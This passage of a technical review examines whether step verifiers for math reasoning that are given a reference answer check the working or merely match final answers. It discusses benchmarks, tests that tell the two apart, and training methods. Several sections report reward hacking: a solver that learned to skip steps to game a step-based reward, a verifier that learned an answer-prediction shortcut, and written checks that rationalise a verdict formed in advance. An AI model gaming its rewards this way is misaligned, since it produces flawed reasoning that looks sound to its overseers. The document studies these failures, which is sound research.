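| Wrong answer | 400 | reject | yes |

Answer matching judges 940 of the 1,000 solutions correctly, but it accepts all 60 flawed solutions that reach the right answer. A verifier that checks the steps can easily score lower. Suppose it accepts 90% of the sound solutions and rejects 80% of the flawed ones, whatever their final answers. It then correctly judges 486 of the 540 sound solutions, 48 of the 60 flawed solutions with right answers, and 320 of the 400 with wrong answers, for a total of 854.

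The same imbalance appears in the squared error. Suppose the verifier gives each solution the one score that minimizes this error, given the evidence it uses. A verifier that uses no evidence gives every solution 0.54. One that matches answers gives 0.9 to the 600 solutions with right answers and 0 to the rest.

| Evidence the verifier uses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.248 |
| The imperfect step check | 0.124 |
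| Answer matching | 0.054 |
| Both | 0.037 |

Learning to check steps lowers the error by 0.124 without the reference, but by only 0.017 once the verifier has the reference and matches answers against it. The reference therefore removes most of the training signal for step checking.

That last 0.017 matters far more in use than its size suggests. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a limit on best-of-*N* for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. If a share *s* of the samples is sound, and the verifier accepts all of those and a share *f* of the flawed ones, the chance of choosing a sound solution approaches

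*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

as the number of samples grows. Here *s* is 0.54 and *f* is 60/460, so answer matching can never choose a sound solution more than 90% of the time. Accepting only solutions that also pass the imperfect step check would raise the limit to about 98%. If a verifier's only mistake is to reject some sound solutions, the limit stays at 100% and it just needs more samples.

### Why matching is easier to learn

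The argument so far assumes that the verifier learns to match answers before it learns to check steps. A result from Uesato and colleagues suggests why it might. They trained a verifier only on final-answer labels, yet it agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77%. They suspect that the model found it simpler to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the candidate's. Reverse verification supplies the answer, so the model only has to make the comparison. If they are right, a verifier that would otherwise learn to check steps should learn to match answers when it is given the reference answer.

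Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, put a similar idea into mathematical form. Their method, TIPS, trains a verifier to write out a check, label every step and then judge the final answer. The reward depends only on that last judgement. They prove a lower bound on how much the written check must reveal about the true step labels, beyond what the model has already extracted from reading the problem and solution:

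information about the steps ≥ *H*(outcome | reading) − *H*_b(*e*) − *H*(outcome | step labels, reading)

Each *H* measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before it writes anything. In the second, *H*_b(*e*) is the uncertainty of an event with probability *e*, the verifier's error rate on outcomes. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome remaining once the step labels are known.

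Suppose the first term is 0.8 bits, the error rate is 5% (which corresponds to 0.29 bits) and the third term is 0.1 bits. The written check must then contain at least 0.8 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.41 bits about the steps. If the input also includes the reference answer, comparing it with the solution's answer almost determines the outcome, and the first term might fall to 0.05 bits. The bound is then negative, so it no longer guarantees that the check contains any information about the steps. The verifier may still check them, but it can get the reward without doing so.

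Fan's group do not test a verifier that receives the reference answer as input, though they list input shortcuts among the conditions that should weaken their method. Universal-PRM-7B also differs from their verifier in that it doesn't write out a check and it learns from step labels, which are its main protection against matching the answer instead of checking the steps.

### How step labels limit the shortcut

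Matching shows that candidate C is wrong but not where. A verifier that reads the steps in order and relies on matching would pass every step until the answer appears, then reject the last one. This happens to be correct for C, because the subtraction is the mistake. But if C had begun with 4 × 3 = 14 and calculated correctly from there, it would have ended at $26, and the verifier would still have rejected the fourth line even though the mistake was in the first.

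How often "blame the last step" succeeds depends on where first errors fall. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the errors in ProcessBench come early, in the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH and in the second to sixth for the two harder collections. Flawed solutions averaged between 5.3 and 8.9 steps. To imitate that pattern, suppose that each of the 1,000 invented solutions has five steps and that the 400 with wrong answers divide as follows:

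| Position of the first error | Share | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 30% | 120 |
| Step 2 | 25% | 100 |
| Step 3 | 20% | 80 |
| Step 4 | 15% | 60 |
| Step 5 | 10% | 40 |

The verifier finds the first error in 40 of the 400 solutions, or 10%, by blaming the last step. It would find 20% if the errors were spread evenly. Under ProcessBench scoring, it is right on all 540 sound solutions but only 40 of the 460 flawed ones, for an F1 of 16%. Its overall verdicts are 94% accurate.

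Universal-PRM-7B scored far above 16% on ProcessBench, with and without the reference, so it cannot be working mainly by marking the last step as wrong. It could still score the last step by matching the solution's answer to the reference. AURORA's labels mark a step as wrong if it inherits an error, so the last step's label is 1 only if the whole solution is sound. At that step, the verifier can see the solution's answer and has exactly the same task as in the table of squared errors. AURORA's loss averages over the steps, so the last step makes up a fifth of the loss for a five-step solution and a tenth for a ten-step one. Answer matching can affect a larger share of the loss when the answer appears before the last step.

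Matching would bring less benefit if labelling stopped at the first error, as it did for Lightman and colleagues. A flawed solution would then have a label on its last step only if its first error were there. That is true of 40 of the solutions with wrong answers and, if errors follow the same pattern in the 60 flawed solutions with right answers, 6 of those. Across all 1,000 last steps, matching lowers the total squared error by 194 under AURORA's rule but by only 36 under this one.

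### What makes the shortcut stronger or weaker

The share of flawed solutions with right answers in the training data matters most, because answer matching loses reward at the last step only on these solutions. If there were none, matching would be perfect at that step and checking would bring no extra reward. If 300 of the 600 solutions with right answers were flawed, which is close to the measured share on the hardest problems in ProcessBench, matching would be right on only 700 of the 1,000 solutions. Such flawed solutions are rarer on easy problems, so easy problems favour matching. Mathematics also favours it more than other fields do in one respect, because wrong working in mathematics usually harms the result, as Uesato's group notes.

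When the outcome influences the step labels, matching the answer can be the verifier's best strategy. Suppose the labelling judge wrongly passes the last step in 45 of the 60 flawed solutions with right answers because the answer matches. A verifier that correctly rejects all 60 disagrees with the labels 45 times, while one that matches answers disagrees 15 times. More data labelled the same way would only reinforce answer matching.

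Labels from sampled continuations go further in rewarding a matching answer. Once a candidate solution has stated its answer, a continuation has nothing left to work out, so the last step's label only records whether that answer matches the reference. But a labeller who can see the reference can still check the steps strictly. Zheng's group gave their experts the reference answers and solutions but told them to verify every step, and the experts marked many errors in solutions with right answers.

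A high reference rate *p* gives the verifier more practice at matching the answer and less at working without it. In the invented example, the step check lowers the error by 0.124 without a reference and by 0.017 with one. At *p* = 0.5 the average reduction is about 0.07, four times the reduction at *p* = 1. The half of the examples without a reference still strongly rewards step checking, and the verifier may carry that skill over to the other half. Even without the reference, Universal-PRM-7B may be able to solve an easy problem itself and match the candidate's result against its own.

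Step labels can give much less protection when the verifier reads the whole solution before scoring. If the final answer doesn't match the reference, the verifier could mark the first step as wrong instead of the last, without checking any steps. With the invented spread of errors, this strategy finds 120 of the 460 first errors and gives an F1 of 41%.

Mostly positive training labels also bias verifiers towards approval. Agrawal's group point out that 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K are positive, although few of the solutions are correct, because a wrong solution often contains many sound steps before its first error. They argue that ordinary cross-entropy training on such data teaches verifiers to approve plausible wrong steps. On PRMBench, a test of step verifiers, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier accepted 95.4% of the right steps but rejected only 30.7% of the wrong ones. A verifier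 that already tends to approve is even less likely to reject B when the answer matches the reference.

Their remedy, PRISM, would also make answer matching less useful. It trains the verifier to rank a right step above a wrong one that follows the same earlier steps. Both steps share a reference answer, so that answer could not distinguish them unless one of them stated a result. PRISM also moves later steps of a solution to earlier positions and treats them as wrong there. For example, the line 50 − 22 = 28 would count as wrong directly after 4 × 3 = 12, even though it contains the right answer. With PRISM, the share of wrong steps that the verifier accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but these experiments did not involve reference answers.

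Models also differ in how much they rely on a reference. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found that models judging the values a language model passes to other software often changed their verdicts when the reference gave a wrong value. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), however, found that models judging answers to factual questions tended to ignore a reference that contradicted what they had already learned.

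### Signs of the shortcut in existing verifiers

Training on outcomes can improve step checking or make it worse, depending on the starting model. Fan's group trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome, which raised the model's ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 77.7. A version of the model built for long reasoning reached 85.2. In three models they tracked during training, outcome accuracy and step accuracy generally rose together.

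In contrast, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on outcomes rose quickly, while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut: predicting whether a solution ends in a wrong answer without properly grounding the step labels it produced. A version of the model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved at both tasks and then levelled off. The researchers think it was protected because it already tended to check step by step. The Instruct model's decline is the clearest case of the predicted failure, although the verifier had neither a reference answer nor step labels to learn from.

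Step labels from sampled continuations seem to produce a milder version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested verifiers on ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. The table combines their results for the three harder collections and compares them with results for flawed solutions that end in a wrong answer. The rates are calculated from their published figures. All three verifiers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

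| Source of step labels | First error found, wrong answer | First error found, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Continuations and a judge in agreement | 60.3% | 55.8% |

The verifier trained only on sampled continuations found errors about a third as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. For the other two verifiers, the rate fell by around five percentage points each. Some of that smaller drop may come from differences between the solutions, since right answers with flawed working are more common on harder problems.

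Zhang's group also looked at which step received the lowest score, because that score largely decides a solution's rank in best-of-*N*. In four published verifiers, the final step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The researchers interpret this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome, but the pattern alone is weak evidence. If a score estimates whether everything so far is sound, it should not rise as the solution continues, so even a perfect verifier could give its lowest score at the end.

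Their comparison of ways to rank solutions is stronger evidence. Using only the last step's score worked better than combining all the scores for verifiers trained on sampled continuations, but worse for verifiers trained on labels from people or a judge model. This pattern would be expected if labels from continuations teach the verifier to predict the result.

Choosing a verifier by its best-of-*N* results can reinforce the drift toward matching answers instead of checking steps. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on three kinds of labels and had each verifier choose among eight solutions per problem. Labels from sampled continuations gave the best average accuracy, 65.9%, followed by the judge's labels at 65.3% and human labels at 64.9%. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a verifier locates errors, the order was reversed, and human labels led sampled continuations by 16.4 points.

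Writing out its checks does not necessarily make a verifier safer, because the written checks may only justify a verdict it already leaned towards. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, read failed checks by Qwen3-8B and concluded that the checks mainly justified "a pre-existing verdict". In one case, the model accepted a line that wrongly simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44, repeating the result instead of recalculating it. In others, it rejected sound steps over trivial wording issues.

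The researchers then tested whether the model's internal state before each check influences the verdict. They collected solutions containing an error that Qwen3-8B sometimes found and sometimes missed. At the paragraph break just before the check of that error, they recorded the model's hidden state, the numbers that represent the text so far. They then subtracted the average state before a miss from the average state before a correct rejection to get a direction towards strictness. Adding this direction to the hidden states at paragraph breaks during new checks cut the number of missed errors on MATH problems by up to 33.3%. A similar direction towards leniency cut wrongful rejections by up to 56.5%.

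These results show that something present before the model writes its check affects the verdict, but they do not show that the verdict is already fixed. With the added strictness, the model worked through the example correctly and reached *x* + 59, so the change may have prompted a more careful check. Zhou's group also did not show that the model's early inclination came from the final answer. A supplied reference could also bias the verdict before the check, but they did not include one. Neither their study nor the one by Zhang's group tests a verifier trained by reverse verification.

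### When the answer is always available

In the 2025 version of their paper, Tan and colleagues do not discuss answer matching or test for it separately. Universal-PRM-7B performs only slightly worse without the reference, so the verifier is unlikely to depend heavily on it, but this average over all solutions does not show how the verifier treats solutions like B.

The best defense of reverse verification is that using the answer is legitimate wherever the answer is always available. Part of the verifier's job is to judge whether C's last line is right, and the reference makes that easier. A team training a solver on problems with an answer key will have that key every time the verifier runs. Uesato et al. likewise consider outcome feedback appropriate when there is a reliable and complete measure of success.

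The final answer may be reliable, but it isn't enough for a step verifier to judge the steps that led to it. Uesato's group quotes a solution in which a model correctly calculates that someone uses 12 face masks every two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". That explanation would serve a student poorly, and a solver rewarded for it would learn to write more like it. A simple program can compare final answers with very little computation, so a step verifier is worth the extra resources only if it checks the working.

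## Tests that tell step checking from answer matching

A verifier can score well on average by matching answers, so a test of step checking needs cases where checking and matching give different verdicts. Five tests can produce such cases by changing the solution or the reference. The table shows how an ideal step checker and a pure answer matcher would handle the four solutions to the shop problem, and whether researchers have run each test on a step verifier trained with references.

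| Test | Step checker | Answer matcher | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only solutions with right answers | accepts A and D, rejects B at step 1 | accepts A, B and D | run on one verifier |
| Change the reference from $28 to $38 | accepts A and D, rejects B at step 1 and C at step 4 | accepts only C | proposal |
| Withhold the reference | gives the same verdicts as before | scores all four alike | run, but only average scores reported |
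| Remove the last step | accepts what remains of A, C and D, rejects B at step 1 | scores all four alike | proposal |
| Offer a valid route unlike the reference solution | accepts D | accepts D | proposal |

### Keeping only right answers

An answer matcher cannot tell A, B and D apart, because all three end at $28. The test needs sound solutions as well as flawed ones, since a verifier that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

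Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *FAPO* on a verifier that always has the reference answer in its prompt, equivalent to *p* = 1. The 4-billion-parameter verifier, FAPO-GenRM-4B, writes out a check and then gives the position of the first error. In training, it received a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether a solution was flawed and −1 otherwise. When it correctly judged a solution to be flawed but misplaced the error, it lost a fraction of a point. Placing B's first error at step 3 instead of step 1 would subtract 2/4, leaving a reward of 0.5.

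The test set contains only ProcessBench solutions whose final answer is correct. Recall is the share of flawed solutions that the verifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the starting model | 69.4% | 97.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, the labelling judge | 85.1% | 90.8% | 87.8% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 87.5% | 91.4% | 89.4% |

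A pure answer matcher would have a recall of zero, so FAPO-GenRM-4B does more than match answers. But its training didn't encourage answer matching, because Ding and colleagues trained it only on solutions with right answers, and a matcher would accept all of those, flawed or not. The starting model already caught nearly all the flawed solutions, and training mainly reduced its false alarms. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when the training data mixes right and wrong answers, as AURORA's does.

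Tan and colleagues could run the same test on Universal-PRM-7B without collecting new data. They have already scored ProcessBench with and without references, and would only need to report results separately for the 521 flawed solutions with right answers.

### Changing or withholding the reference

Changing the reference answer from $28 to $38 doesn't change the arithmetic in the four candidates, so a step checker should keep its verdicts. An answer matcher would start accepting C and rejecting the others.

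*Judging Against the Reference* swapped references in this way for 13 general-purpose judges of factual answers. On science questions, random swaps lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's only fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. These judges were supposed to follow the reference, so low accuracy means they ignored it. A step verifier should ignore a wrong reference, so the same behaviour would count in its favour.

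The choice of wrong reference also affects the result. Llama's accuracy fell by 59.8 points when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, but by only 13.2 when it was plausible. Judges seem to disregard absurd references more readily. For the shop problem, $38 is therefore a better test than $9,000, which a verifier might ignore even if it usually matches answers.

A change of verdict does not prove that a verifier has skipped the check, because a reliable answer key is legitimate evidence. Suppose the key is right 99% of the time and a verifier without the key is 90% sure that A's last line is correct. If the key disagrees with that line, the probability that it is correct falls to about 8%. If the verifier is 99.99% sure, the probability falls only to about 99%. The test should therefore use steps as easy as 50 − 22, which a competent verifier can check with near certainty.

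A simpler test is to withhold the reference answer. Universal-PRM-7B performs only slightly worse on average without it, so it can do more than match answers. But it could still be checking steps when it has no reference and matching answers when it has one. If so, it would reject a solution that has a wrong step but a correct final answer when the reference is withheld, and accept the same solution when the reference is given.

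An average can hide this change because the reference also helps with solutions like C. ProcessBench has 1,700 flawed solutions with wrong answers and 521 with right answers. If the reference helped the verifier find the error in 5% more of the 1,700, that would offset missing it in 16% more of the 521.

### Removing the last step and changing the route

Removing the last line of each candidate in the shop problem leaves no final answer to match. A step checker can still reject B at 4 × 3 = 14. It should accept what remains of C, because C's only error was in the removed line, so the test is most informative for solutions with earlier errors. If the answer first appears before the last step, the tester has to remove everything from that point on.

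For a left-to-right verifier such as Universal-PRM-7B, removing the last step cannot change the earlier scores, so the test only measures how well those scores locate errors. The test reveals more about a verifier that reads the whole solution first, because removing the answer might change its verdict on the first line. If FAPO-GenRM-4B found B's error only after the $28 was removed, the matching answer must have kept it from detecting the error.

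A verifier that writes out its checks allows another version of this test, which cuts off the check instead of the solution. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed the measurement for solvers. They stop a model's reasoning after *k* of its *T* tokens, and calculate the probability *pₖ* that it would already give its eventual answer. The score averages the difference between that probability and the final one, *p*_T:

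CIR = (1/*T*) × Σₖ JS(*pₖ*, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. For a verifier, it would mean the written check made little difference to the verdict. The score would therefore help test Zhou and colleagues' suspicion that written checks often justify a verdict the model already favours.

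Candidate D tests for a different shortcut, comparing a solution line by line with a reference solution such as A. Adding a flawed version of D, with the lines 50 − 14 = 36 and 36 − 8 = 28, distinguishes all three kinds of verifier. A step checker accepts D and rejects the flawed version, an answer matcher accepts both, and a line-by-line matcher rejects both.

### How common right-answer flawed solutions are

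How much answer matching matters depends on how often solvers reach right answers through wrong steps. The two largest sets of human checks come from ProcessBench and *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many right-answer solutions people found to be flawed.

| Problems | ProcessBench (twelve models) | Mang and colleagues (one 4-billion-parameter model, trained in two ways) |
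|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | not tested |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 44 of 316 (13.9%) |
| AMC 2023 | not tested | 107 of 236 (45.3%) |
| AIME 2024 | not tested | 29 of 71 (40.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 124 of 236 (52.5%) |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | not tested |

Zheng and colleagues found that the rate rose with difficulty for all the models, and that no model was much worse than the others. Their figures may be too low. The benchmark dropped 30% of solutions because experts didn't agree on them, and experts disagreed more often about flawed solutions than about sound ones, so the dropped solutions may have included a higher share of flawed ones than those it kept.

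The rates also depend on how strict the readers are. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws in right-answer solutions into six types. The most common type, with 34 cases, was ignoring a condition on an operation, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. Another 21 cases came from testing a few examples and declaring a general rule. Solutions with either flaw leave a gap in the argument but may contain no false calculation. Candidate B, where two errors cancel, would belong to another type, with 15 cases, in which an error doesn't affect the result.

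The "miracle steps" in the paper's title are a type of flaw, with 21 cases, in which a solution goes wrong or becomes incoherent and then suddenly states the correct result. To find out how a model could do this, the researchers made it answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers from its original training data, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

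Stronger models from 2025 made such errors too. The researchers selected 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed working. GPT-5 had flawed working in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Because the researchers chose the problems to provoke such errors, these rates are a poor guide to how often the errors occur in ordinary use.

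Ordinary reinforcement learning may not make flawed working less common among right answers. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with final-answer rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed working stayed at about 30%. They used Qwen3-32B to find the flaws, so the exact figure is less informative than its stability.

An automatic judge can distort such figures considerably. Mang's group used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their larger comparisons and had people check 859 of its verdicts. It missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 they considered sound. People therefore considered about a quarter of the solutions it flagged to be sound. The paper's 98.1% "precision" is instead the share of solutions accepted by Gemini that people also accepted.

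### PRIME

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether verifiers notice when a right answer does not follow from the working. The researchers began with more than seven million problems from university textbooks and examinations in mathematics, science and engineering. A language model removed questions that lacked a single, checkable answer. Three stronger models then attempted the rest, and the researchers dropped any problem for which no model reached the textbook answer.

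Several models wrote solutions to the remaining problems. To find solutions that were hard to judge, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, assess each one eight times and kept only those that got split verdicts. Eighteen experts then labelled whether each final answer was right and whether the working was sound and led to it. The benchmark has about 2,530 solutions, of which about 17% are "lucky guesses", the paper's name for right answers with flawed working.

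The verifier receives the reference answer. Outcome accuracy measures only how well it judges the final answer. For overall accuracy, the verifier should accept a solution only if both the answer and the working are right. The last column gives accuracy on the lucky guesses, which the paper reports for only some models.

| Verifier | Outcome accuracy | Overall accuracy | Lucky guesses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
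| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 91.52% | 88.56% | not reported |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 90.15% | 88.09% | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 91.57% | 87.97% | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.99% | 81.64% | 45.92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.77% | 77.32% | 29.37% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 88.17% | 74.28% | 9.09% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.68% | 73.29% | 4.66% |

SCI-Verifier-4B and CompassVerifier-32B were trained specifically to compare answers with a reference, so they accept nearly all the lucky guesses. Their results show that a verifier can judge nearly 90% of final answers correctly without checking the working.

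Overall accuracy is a poor measure of step checking even on this benchmark. A program that compared final answers perfectly would fail only on the lucky guesses and score about 83%. GPT-OSS-120B scores lower, even though it rejects almost half of the lucky guesses. The leading models score above 83%, so they must be checking some of the working. GPT-OSS-120B is also at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues chose the solutions based on its inconsistency.

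### What answer matching costs in training

A solver trained with an answer-matching verifier is in effect learning from final-answer rewards, so comparing those rewards with ones that also depend on the working helps estimate how much the shortcut hurts the solver. Wang and Guo's group made this comparison, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge for both rewards. B earns 1 under the outcome-only reward. The process-aware reward gives a solution 1 only if the judge approves both the answer and the working, so B should earn nothing.

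| Test | 8B solver, outcome only | 8B solver, process-aware | 14B solver, outcome only | 14B solver, process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04% | 29.64% | 28.85% | 37.14% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65% | 22.40% | 21.61% | 30.73% |
| Beyond-AIME | 7.94% | 10.94% | 11.27% | 18.58% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.18% | 45.45% | 45.17% | 50.66% |
| SuperGPQA | 26.91% | 31.00% | 41.26% | 31.60% |
| MATH-500 | 83.20% | 86.40% | 85.00% | 91.20% |
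| MMLU-Pro | 64.90% | 66.12% | 68.86% | 69.61% |
| Average | 37.12% | 41.70% | 43.15% | 47.07% |

All these tests count only final answers, so rewarding flawed working seems to lead to fewer right answers as well as worse reasoning. The process-aware reward helped even though its judge missed more than half of the lucky guesses in PRIME. The main exception is SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, where the larger solver's score fell by almost ten points. The paper calls the improvements consistent and does not explain this fall. It also reports no repeated training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

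Across five verifiers, overall accuracy on PRIME correlated closely with the average score of the solvers trained with them (*R*² = 0.94 for the smaller solver and 0.92 for the larger one). But five verifiers are too few to show which of their abilities mattered, and the ones that caught more lucky guesses were generally better at judging answers too.

Mang's group replaced final-answer rewards with scores from a rubric, a list of what any valid solution to a particular problem has to establish. For the shop problem, a rubric might award points for the correct cost of each purchase and for subtracting both from $50, in either order. Gemini wrote the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to score solutions against them from 0 to 10. This model detected flawed solutions that reached the right answer with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing step verifier. Still, 17.6%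 of the right-answer solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

Solvers trained on the rubric scores did better than those trained on final answers on all four mathematics benchmarks. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and working that Gemini accepted. The rubric-trained solver solved 62.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for the solver trained on final answers. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, but it agreed with human readers almost equally often for the two solvers (87.9% and 88.4%), so its judgments were probably not biased much towards the rubric-trained one.

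The types of error also changed. The number of solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and the number that ignored a condition on an operation fell from 232 to 113. But the number with errors that did not affect the answer, as in candidate B, rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this to longer solutions, which have more places for small slips. Their counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so the counts may overstate how much the errors fell.

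FAPO comes closest to testing how a step verifier trained with references affects a solver. Its reward is 1 for a sound solution, −1 for a wrong answer, and 0 for a right answer whose steps the verifier, FAPO-GenRM-4B, marks as flawed. A 32-billion-parameter solver averaged 54.8% across six benchmarks when trained with this reward and 51.0% when trained with final-answer rewards. Training with the FAPO reward took less than 20% longer.

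The FAPO solver's working also appeared to improve. As graded by Qwen3-32B, the share of right answers with flawed working fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where guessing is easier. People also read 60 right answers from each solver, 20 per benchmark, and found flawed working in 15 from the ordinary solver and 9 from the FAPO solver. That is also an improvement, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

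A reward based on checking steps can still be unsafe. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps before the first error. The solver learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, and its progress stalled. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, likewise describe training directly on step scores as unstable. They instead use the step verifier to select training examples, keeping right answers whose steps score well and wrong answers whose steps score badly. An answer matcher would score every right answer well and every wrong one badly, so this selection would keep every example.

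When a team already has the answer key, a verifier that only matches answers adds nothing to a simple comparison program for results like $28. Some judges are given only this task. Yan and colleagues, for example, instructed theirs to compare the final results and ignore errors in the working. But a language model can help when answers come in many formats. Math-Verify, which compares answers by fixed rules, does not recognise "4pi" as 4π. Its outcome accuracy on PRIME was 67.71%, about 21 points below CompassVerifier-32B.

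Even that advantage made little difference in training. The 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 35.04% when Math-Verify supplied the reward and 34.17% when CompassVerifier-32B did. The 14-billion-parameter solver averaged 39.07% and 40.68%, respectively.

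## Training a verifier without the reference to imitate one that has it

A verifier that has the reference answer in its input can match a candidate solution against it. One way to prevent this is to keep the reference out of the verifier's input and use it only to improve the training signal, as GenRM and Mirror-Critique do with written checks. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, introduce self-trained verification (STV), which makes a model its own teacher by giving it two prompts. As the teacher, the model receives the problem, a candidate solution and the reference solution. As the student, it doesn't receive the reference, and it learns to respond as the teacher would.

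This verifier reads a finished solution and writes a verdict, accept or reject, with feedback on what is wrong. It does not score every step. For candidate C, useful feedback would be that 50 − 22 is 28, not 38. After a rejection, the solver uses the feedback to revise its solution, and the verifier checks the new version. This repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or the rounds run out.

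Final-answer labels can teach a verifier to reject C, but not to identify the subtraction as the mistake. Wu and Raghunathan assume that a model that cannot find a flaw on its own often can when it has a correct solution for comparison.

### Imitation and the verdict reward

The training loss has two terms:

*L* = E[JS(*V*ₛ(· | *x*, *y*), *V*ₜ(· | *x*, *y*\*, *y*))] + *λL*_verdict

Here *x* is the problem, *y* the candidate and *y*\* the reference. *V*ₛ and *V*ₜ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to possible responses, and *λ* sets the weight of the verdict term.

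The first term makes the student imitate the teacher. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)

Suppose the student's feedback on candidate B begins "The first mistake is in step", and the only plausible next tokens are "1" and "3". If the teacher gives "1" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%, the divergence is 0.13, out of a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69). Training raises the student's probability of "1".

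The student writes the text on which it is compared with the teacher. This is called on-policy distillation. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the student would learn to reproduce feedback written by the teacher. It would practise continuing text it might not have written itself, and could make mistakes once its own wording differed from the teacher's.

The second term gives the student a reward of 1 for accepting a solution with the right final answer or rejecting one with a wrong final answer, and 0 otherwise. The student therefore earns the reward for accepting A, B or D and for rejecting C. If it notices B's two errors and rejects B, it gets 0. This term alone favours accepting flawed solutions that have the right answer, so only the teacher's feedback can teach the student to reject them.

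### Twenty rounds of checking and revising

In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B was both solver and verifier. Wu and Raghunathan took difficult problems from DAPO, a collection of competition mathematics, and had the model attempt each one 32 times. Their Hard split contains problems the model solved at least once but in fewer than 20% of attempts, and their Hardest split contains those it never solved. They trained the verifier on both splits and removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, which left about 150 test problems in each split. They ran 32 separate loops of up to 20 rounds on each test problem.

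| Training method | What the verifier learns from | Effect on the solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | soon levels off |
| Verdict reward alone | whether its verdict agrees with the final answer | slight gain |
| Meta-verifier | a reward that includes another model's grade for its feedback | little effect |
| Supervised fine-tuning | responses written by the teacher | no gain |
| STV | the teacher's probabilities and the verdict reward | up to twice the accuracy with no training |

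The meta-verifier comparison is only approximate, because the researchers did not have access to the meta-verifier from the earlier work they were imitating and used GPT-5.2 to grade the feedback instead. It is more surprising that supervised fine-tuning failed, since GenRM and Mirror-Critique both learned from written checks. Those methods discarded checks that reached the wrong verdict, which may explain part of the difference.

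With the STV verifier, the solver's final accuracy was 27.4% on Hard and 5.5% on Hardest. The doubling does not apply to Hard. In a comparison of verifier sizes, training the 8-billion-parameter verifier raised the solver's accuracy by about a third, from 20.6% to 27.4%. Accuracy was 26.4% with a 4-billion-parameter STV verifier and 21.7% with a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

Wu and Raghunathan also point out that their 8-billion-parameter solver beat Qwen3-32B, which scored 17.8% on Hard and 2.7% on Hardest. But the larger model had no verifier, while the smaller one could revise its solution up to 20 times. On Hard, the smaller model beat Qwen3-32B even with an untrained verifier, so revision alone was enough to outperform the larger model there.

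The STV verifier checked solutions better than the untrained one. When both had accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of the STV verifier's acceptances were correct. Comparing them at the same share matters because stricter verdicts could produce a gain like this without better checking. The solver fails more than 80% of its attempts at these problems, so a verifier that rejected everything would usually be right, and each rejection gives the solver another try.

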